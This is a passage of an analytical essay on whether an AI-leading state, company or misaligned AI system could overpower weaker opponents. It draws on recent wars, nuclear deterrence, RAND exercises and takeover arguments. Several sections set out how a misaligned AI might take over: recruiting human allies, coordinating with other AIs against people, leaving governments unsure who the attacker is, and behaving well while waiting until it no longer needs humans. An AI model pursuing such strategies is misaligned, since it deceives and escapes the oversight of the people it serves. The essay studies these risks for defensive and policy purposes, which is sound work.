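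Adoption delays hurt a leader only if its rivals adopt faster. Suppose the leader needs 12 months to field a new weapon after designing it, and a rival that designs the same weapon seven months later also needs 12. The leader then has the weapon to itself for seven months. If the rival needs only six months to field it, the leader has it to itself for just one. China makes most of the world's small drone parts, so as the rival it might well field cheap weapons faster than the leader. A leader that used AI to run its factories and train its soldiers could reverse this, but it would first have to overcome the barriers in the table.

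The evidence here also supports Scharre's argument that affordable AI helps smaller forces. Steckler reports that a Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 a drone. He also quotes an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10 or 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent, though the strikes are still not very precise. A follower doesn't need the world's best language model to guide drones this way. Having the best model helps the leader more in intelligence analysis, weapons research and hacking.

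### What a cleverer opponent could still not do

Weisiger starts from the fact that opponents try to be unpredictable. If an attacker must choose between two mountain passes and the defender tosses a coin to decide which one to guard, even a perfect planner will run into the defenders half the time. Some famous victories were gambles of this kind. In 1940, French and British generals could have cut off and encircled the German army coming through the Ardennes if they had recognised the plan sooner. Weisiger argues that a superhuman planner could pick the best gamble but could still lose it.

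Choosing at random which pass to guard doesn't protect a defender if the attacker can watch the troops march there. The argument for randomizing is therefore strong against an opponent with better planning, but weaker against one with better sensors. The evidence on sensors is mixed. Iran's tunnels defeated the best surveillance in the world, while Armenian troops under constant observation could not supply their front.

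Weisiger also expects any weapon that matters to become the enemy's main target, so the leader would have to keep replacing its equipment. The shortage of interceptors after the Iran war supports this. The need to replace equipment is the limit that automated factories would most directly remove. Weisiger accepts that the gap between modern armies and badly prepared ones would grow even wider.

Weisiger thinks hacking is the area where AI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin. The experiment on software repair, in which AI attackers got past nearly every revised defence, supports this. But breaking into programs is not the same as disabling a country. Russia has had every reason to use its best cyberattacks on Ukraine and has not shut the country down. Weisiger adds that an AI has no reliable way into a computer with no network connection. The Stuxnet program did reach the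 isolated computers that ran Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably on a memory stick, and destroyed about 1,000 of the centrifuges by 2010. However, the attack took careful preparation for one target, and Iran replaced the centrifuges.

Anthropic used its brief lead in hacking to help others secure their software. An aggressive state would keep such a lead secret and use it once, at the start of a war. That could do serious damage to a modern army that depends on networks, but much less to one with the old helicopters and rifles Steckler's company had.

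Weisiger's last limit is political: victorious armies have struggled to govern people who reject them, and suspicion that a message came from an enemy's AI might strengthen resistance further. This is a good argument that a leader would struggle to make conquered people obey. It matters less if the leader only wants to stop everyone else from building rival AI, the narrower test that Pimpale proposes.

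### Nuclear retaliation

Even the narrower aim has to contend with nuclear weapons, because some of the states most able to build rival AI have them. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, says the leader must reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to an acceptable level. Nets, decoys and guerrillas have little to do with that retaliation. A second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack, depends on submarines, mobile missiles and hardened command posts, which are among the most advanced things a state builds.

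*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* summarises an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in which the two researchers argue that AI probably won't end deterrence. One of their examples is a first strike that destroys 95 percent of the enemy's arsenal. If the enemy had 1,000 warheads, 50 would survive. For a 99 percent chance that none survived, the attacker's chance of missing each warhead could be no higher than about 1 in 100,000, assuming the misses were independent. Warheads are grouped in submarines and silos, so the attacker has fewer targets to find, but one overlooked submarine could carry dozens of warheads.

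Rodriguez notes in an account of the same interview that nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a cyberattack on the networks that link leaders to their weapons is the most likely way to prevent retaliation. Some states have also prepared for that, with systems meant to launch weapons even if their command networks are down.

Aschenbrenner thinks the leader in AI could disable a rival's nuclear forces. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, and millions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage the weapons. Past campaigns against hidden missiles give reason to doubt this so far. After the Gulf War, which he uses as a benchmark, the coalition could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed a single mobile Scud launcher. Iran soon reopened most of its missile sites after they were bombed. But neither campaign had the tools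 he describes.

Time is the more worrying part of his case. The United States began building its new Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish the first in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). In OpenAI's scenario of tenfold progress in undersea sensing, before the last boat's first deployment the science would already be fifty years past what planners expected by the end of that boat's service. A nuclear force therefore adapts much more slowly than a drone workshop. According to AI Frontiers, a country with weaker AI might also be unable to build countermeasures quickly enough. Simple countermeasures such as more launchers, more tunnels and an order to fire on warning would still help, though firing on warning would make an accidental war more likely.

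If retaliation can be prevented at all, the attacker needs near certainty about every weapon at the same moment. That requires a much larger lead than winning a conventional war does, and the other side must fail to notice it in time. A rival that did notice might attack first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who believes AI will bring a decisive advantage should also expect rivals to go to war to prevent it. Data centres would be large, immobile targets, like the radar that Iran destroyed in Jordan. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely such a war is, and that rivals may not believe an American advantage would last.

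A country that failed to overcome nuclear deterrence could still dominate many others, because most states have no nuclear weapons and some have no nuclear ally.

### A company without an army

Most of these arguments concern governments, but companies build the leading models. A company has no army or territory and must operate under a government's laws. A government that wanted to stop it could use simple measures, such as sending police with a warrant, cutting the electricity to a data centre or ordering its agencies to stop using the company's products, as the US government did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic.

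No company has much of a lead over the next, either. On the ranking that put the best Chinese model at 47, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best models from OpenAI and Google each scored 62.

Davidson nevertheless finds it "surprisingly plausible", though unlikely, that one company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, which totals about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion of factories and robots that could build more of themselves, and these doubled every month, it would pass that total in nine months. Davidson estimates that such capital would double about once a year at first, and at that rate it would take nearly nine years. He has since come to think growth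 could be faster, because a company might have much better AI than he first assumed by the time it started building. A government would have years, or at least months, to notice that a private firm was acquiring as much industry as a great power.

A company has one advantage over a country. It can refuse to sell anything that would help a rival catch up, while a country's businesses compete to sell their inventions abroad.

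The British East India Company shows that a firm can acquire an army and rule tens of millions of people, but it did so under a royal charter and far from London. Parliament ended the company's rule in India within about a year of the 1857 rebellion. An AI company would be more exposed because its offices and many of its computers would be within reach of the government it might defy.

A leading AI developer is more likely to gain power through a state than on its own. Patell and Guest note that governments can buy a company's capabilities, as the Pentagon did in 2025 with contracts worth up to $200 million for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Foreign governments may not distinguish much between a company and its government anyway, since Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go program as an extension of American power. Davidson considers a scenario in which a small group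 stages a coup with the help of obedient AI that runs the government and much of the economy. Such a group would control an army and could block trade more ruthlessly than an elected government, but it would still face the same nuclear-armed states abroad.

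## What the evidence says about a misaligned AI system

A small group that used obedient AI to seize a government would still be made up of people, who need allies and can turn on each other. If the opponent were a misaligned AI system, all of humanity would be on the low-tech side. Every war described so far was between people, so the argument that the weaker side can adapt depends here on whether the things that protected weaker people from stronger ones would also protect them from software.

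Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. He reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that exploding all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, and that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The team could not rule out extinction from two other kinds of catastrophe. It concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems that could do it, the ability to win human help and stay hidden for long enough, and the ability to carry on without people.

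Gaining control is much easier than causing extinction. In May 1940 the Dutch army, defending a country of about nine million people, surrendered after five days, when bombing had killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht too. A system that wanted obedience might need to do little more than that, so Vermeer's four conditions set too high a bar for gaining control. Allies abroad drove the Germans out of the Netherlands by 1945, but a world that had surrendered as a whole would have no such allies.

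Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone without being smarter than people. He assumes a system that can do anything a person working remotely can do. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

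Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) consider a much more capable opponent, a superintelligence, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They titled their chapter on a conflict with it "We'd Lose" (*Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website). In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's reviewer accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no particular wish for people to live well could probably kill everyone, but complains that the book leaves other assumptions undefended.

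Karnofsky's version is easier to check against the historical record because it assumes AI systems with only human ability. The weaker side could no longer hope to win by numbers, at least in planning, research and hacking. But several hundred million AI systems with the skills of office workers would not be an army, and at the start people would still own the factories, the power stations and most of the weapons.

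### An opponent that may not need people

Weaker sides have often won by convincing an occupier that staying wasn't worth the losses. France left Algeria partly because French voters had tired of the war. A misaligned system would have no voters, and it might want nothing that people could withhold, which would leave guerrillas little to bargain with. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* illustrates such indifference with suburban developers, who can wipe out the local wolves by destroying their habitat without ever thinking about wolves. According to Rodriguez, Kokotajlo similarly expects extinction by default because a superintelligent system could pursue its goals better without people, even though it would not hate them.

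Until machines can run an economy, though, the system would need people to keep the power on, make its chips and repair its computers. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* presents two sharply different forecasts of when that will change. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could keep growing its own population after every human had died, and thinks AI will more likely than not reach that point within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, puts the chance of that happening within 20 years below 10 percent. His median forecast is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

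Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands, but the robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks they mainly lack good enough software. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, because a human hand has a far better sense of touch and a human body can work for decades with little repair. Lee also points to the slow spread of much simpler machines. Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels, worked well six years before the interview and seemed about to appear everywhere, but they still have not done so.

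The table shows how quickly robots could replace people if factories made 10,000 robots in the first year and an AI-run economy needed 100 million, the low end of a range Lee mentions. The growth rates and robot lifetimes are invented.

| Yearly production | Year in which 100 million are working, if robots never wear out | The same, if each robot lasts a week |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles each year | 14th | 20th |
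| Triples each year | 10th | 13th |

Cotra's ten-year timetable would therefore require roughly an annual tripling, starting at once, and durable robots. Cotra expects AI to become much more intelligent in the meantime, which could speed up production, and thinks it might invent a technology that makes humanoid robots unnecessary. Lee's timetable fits the past better, since armies and factories have nearly always taken longer to adopt machines than the inventors expected. But industry has never had millions of skilled AI engineers, who could make adoption faster.

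Cotra guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. A system that attacked today would be like an occupier who needs the population, and people could strike, sabotage or stop coming to work. Their leverage would shrink as AI came to need fewer of them. Cotra notes that once it needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a few willing or coerced helpers might be enough. Competition is pushing in that direction because, by Kokotajlo's account, whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence will gain unheard-of economic and military advantages.

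### Learning at machine speed

Human opponents have usually been slow to correct themselves. Armies around the world kept buying armoured vehicles through decades of defeats by insurgents. An AI system made up of many copies could pass a lesson from one copy to all the others at once, without having to persuade generals or train recruits. It could also keep learning during a conflict, which KataGo and most other machines that people have beaten did not do.

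Thinking is only one part of the adaptation cycle. Suppose a countermeasure takes one week to work out and five more to build, deliver and get working. A system that thought a thousand times faster would finish the first week's work in about ten minutes but still need the other five weeks. It would have a nearly complete advantage only where the countermeasure was entirely software, such as a new way of steering a drone around jamming. People would do better to rely on things that nobody can change by rewriting code, such as tunnels, distance and messages on paper.

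Experiments take time too. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of the people who run particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will probably train AI on that knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable system could learn new tasks by trial and error. Both answers are plausible, but even a system that learns quickly would need working machines to practice on.

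Kokotajlo suggests that a takeover could avoid the delay because it might need no new physical technology. Better software for existing drones, missile defences and intelligence systems, along with skilful propaganda, could be enough. The wars in Ukraine and Iran partly support this. Software made cheap drones more accurate and sped up the choice of targets, but it did not produce more interceptors or find what Iran had buried.

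Physical delays can also hurt the defender more than the attacker. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators authorised the vaccine only in December, after trials. An attacker who chooses when to strike can build everything beforehand, whereas the defender's delay begins with the attack. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, therefore doubt that investment in defensive technology can keep up. They think some technologies, including biological weapons, are much easier to use for attack than to defend against. In Ukraine the cheap countermeasure to a new weapon was often a net or a new frequency, but the next weapon may not have a cheap countermeasure.

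### Allies in place of armies

The Spaniards who took Mexico were a tiny part of the army that fought for them, and Kokotajlo thinks an AI system could also win mainly by getting humans to fight for it. He imagines a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers. The advised group wins, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers, with loyal humans to put down the rest. In his account, a would-be ruler has to look like the side that everyone expects everyone else to join, but does not have to beat everybody.

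This argument weakens the common reassurance that many companies and governments will have AI and keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that such a balance does not help if the AI systems have more in common with one another than with humans and coordinate against humans. Kokotajlo adds that conquerors need not be united. Cortés invaded Mexico against orders and had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves before they had finished conquering Peru.

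The central question is whether AI systems would cooperate with one another, and the history of human wars offers little evidence about that. Copies of one system could plausibly share aims. Systems trained differently by rival companies have less obvious reason to cooperate, and one of them might expect a reward for telling its owners about a plot. Karnofsky assumes coordination to ask what would follow, which is a legitimate way to examine the danger, but he does not estimate how likely coordination is.

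Conquest by recruiting allies also has limits. One reader of Kokotajlo's talk informally estimated that large pre-modern empires rarely grew beyond about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split within a generation. Another commenter suggested that distance and mixed loyalties make larger empires harder to hold. An AI system might escape this limit because its copies could communicate instantly, but its human allies would still quarrel. They would also have more reason than the Tlaxcalans to distrust a powerful newcomer, because they could read how Spain later broke its treaties with its native allies.

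Opponents can also unite, if they know whom to unite against. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises on this problem. The 50 participants were 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers on a day when a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and similar attacks had struck around the world. The advisers did not know who was responsible.

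If China had carried out the attack, the players regarded it as an act of war and wanted forces ready to pre-empt a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks, but preparing to fight China would have made that very difficult. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents with unknown motives had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

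Each exercise lasted two hours, and its designers wrote the spread of the agents into the script, so the results don't show whether a real system could spread that way. They are better evidence about how governments might respond. Many players thought that an effective response at that stage might be nearly impossible. They also thought the government was poorly able to shut down particular systems, and noted that the United States had no plan for doing so. In an ordinary war both armies know who is attacking them, but an AI system might be able to divide its opponents without recruiting any of them, by leaving them unsure who the attacker is.

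### An opponent that waits

In every case in the record, the weaker side began adapting when it met the new weapon. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would never give people that chance. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on their book's website, they write that an AI that could kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last moment. They think humanity has essentially lost once such an AI exists as an opponent.

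The argument is logically sound for a system that is capable enough to foresee its opponents' reactions and patient enough to wait. Cotra's point about dependence gives such a system a reason to wait, since it would need people less over time. But the argument is weak as a prediction because almost any observation fits it. Good behaviour could mean that a system is safe or that it is waiting. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run a company that aims to automate work, make this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), their reply to the book. Lawfare's review notes that Yudkowsky's pessimism has stayed the same since 2022 while AI has changed a great deal. A theory that is hard to test can still be right, but people then have to judge it by its premises, and the premises of this one remain in dispute.

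A more hopeful possibility is that weaker misaligned systems will attempt something harmful and fail before a stronger one succeeds. In past conflicts, people seem to have learned quickly from failures they could see, such as a jammer not stopping a roadside bomb, and a failed attempt by an AI system would be visible too.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such disasters could happen, but doubt that people would draw the right conclusion from them, because a much less capable system would have caused them. They also describe what they call the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. The first person to raise an alarm raises it too early, others rightly dismiss it, and the alarm is much harder to raise again when it is justified. Karnofsky compares the problem to civil wars and revolutions, in which signs of trouble appear beforehand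 but people go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see that others will join them.

Warnings could also come from an AI system's control of physical equipment. Vermeer's team lists such control among the requirements, and factories, power plants and laboratories are harder to hide than intentions. Smith and colleagues found that players wanted to know in advance which equipment was in use, who owned it and how to switch it off. That knowledge would help even if nobody knew the system's aims. It would help much less if governments and companies had handed over the equipment voluntarily, which Karnofsky expects because it will be profitable.

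Human armies have also missed clear warnings. Israeli intelligence had Hamas's plan for more than a year before the attack but judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. Similarly, people can learn from weaker AI systems only if they believe that the next one might be more capable.

### Blind spots

Superhuman Go programs lost to a simple trick that an average player could learn, and KataGo's developer and outside researchers failed three times to remove the weakness completely. A misaligned system might well have similar flaws, and all its copies would share them. One trick rarely works on every soldier in an army, because people differ, but a trick that exploits a shared flaw could work on every copy of a system, even if there were a hundred million.

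The Go researchers could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo, but people fighting a misaligned system would start without one. Players in the RAND exercises asked for the ability to capture versions of a rogue model and analyse them quickly, which is the nearest equivalent. A captured copy would let defenders practise in private. It would go out of date if the system kept changing, but it might still help, because flaws in Go programs often survived in related forms after a repair.

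The system could also look for its own flaws before its opponents did, using more computing power than they had. The evidence from KataGo for this approach is mixed, since retraining made new attacks much harder to find but never ruled them out. So a system could probably make itself hard to exploit, but it could never be sure that it had found every flaw. If it understood this, it would have a reason to avoid a conflict that it could lose because of a single surprise.

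Nobody can count on finding such a surprise in time. A ring of stones can win a whole game of Go, but in a war a trick that fools a sensor usually wins one encounter, as the Marines' cardboard box did, and the opponent may have corrected the error by the next day. Blind spots are more useful to people who already have some other way of surviving, because they can keep trying.

### Preparing before there is an opponent

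The weaker sides that adapted best had often done most of their preparation in peacetime, as Iran did over four decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend similar preparation for AI, though they doubt that a superintelligence will slip out of control in the way Yudkowsky and Soares describe. They emphasise an AI system's power to act in the world more than its intelligence, and people decide how much access to give it. Their main policy is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. They prefer this to restricting powerful AI to a few trusted holders, because relying on so few creates single points of failure.

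Resilience suits a dispersed opponent, and one of the strongest findings in the record is that dispersal helps a weaker side survive. Insurgents in small groups withstood attacks that would have paralysed a centralised state. Players in the RAND exercises faced a more alarming scenario and reached similar ideas. They wanted backup systems for essential services, secure communications and a response plan written in advance, and they valued measures that would help whoever the attacker was. Other RAND work examines Cold War civil defence and preparations against terrorism after 11 September 2001 as possible models.

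Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weakest in assuming that people will limit access. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, but the Pentagon used a commercial language model in its targeting software during the Iran war. Some organisations are less cautious than others, and competition rewards them.

Barnett and Scher consider a worldwide halt to advanced AI development the most credible way to avoid human extinction. They want governments to build the technical and legal means for a halt, which they call an "Off Switch", and then use them. Vermeer opposes shutting AI development down because people care a great deal about its benefits, and prefers safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better monitoring of pandemics. The two proposals are partly compatible, since a government could build the means to stop AI and the means to survive it at the same time.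 Resilience is the better protection against a system of roughly human ability that still needs power stations and repair crews, but the opponent that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine could only be stopped beforehand.

Cotra wants researchers to map every step in producing chips, power and robots, and to track how many people AI still needs at each step. Lee agreed that the number would matter, but neither could estimate today's number more precisely than tens of millions.
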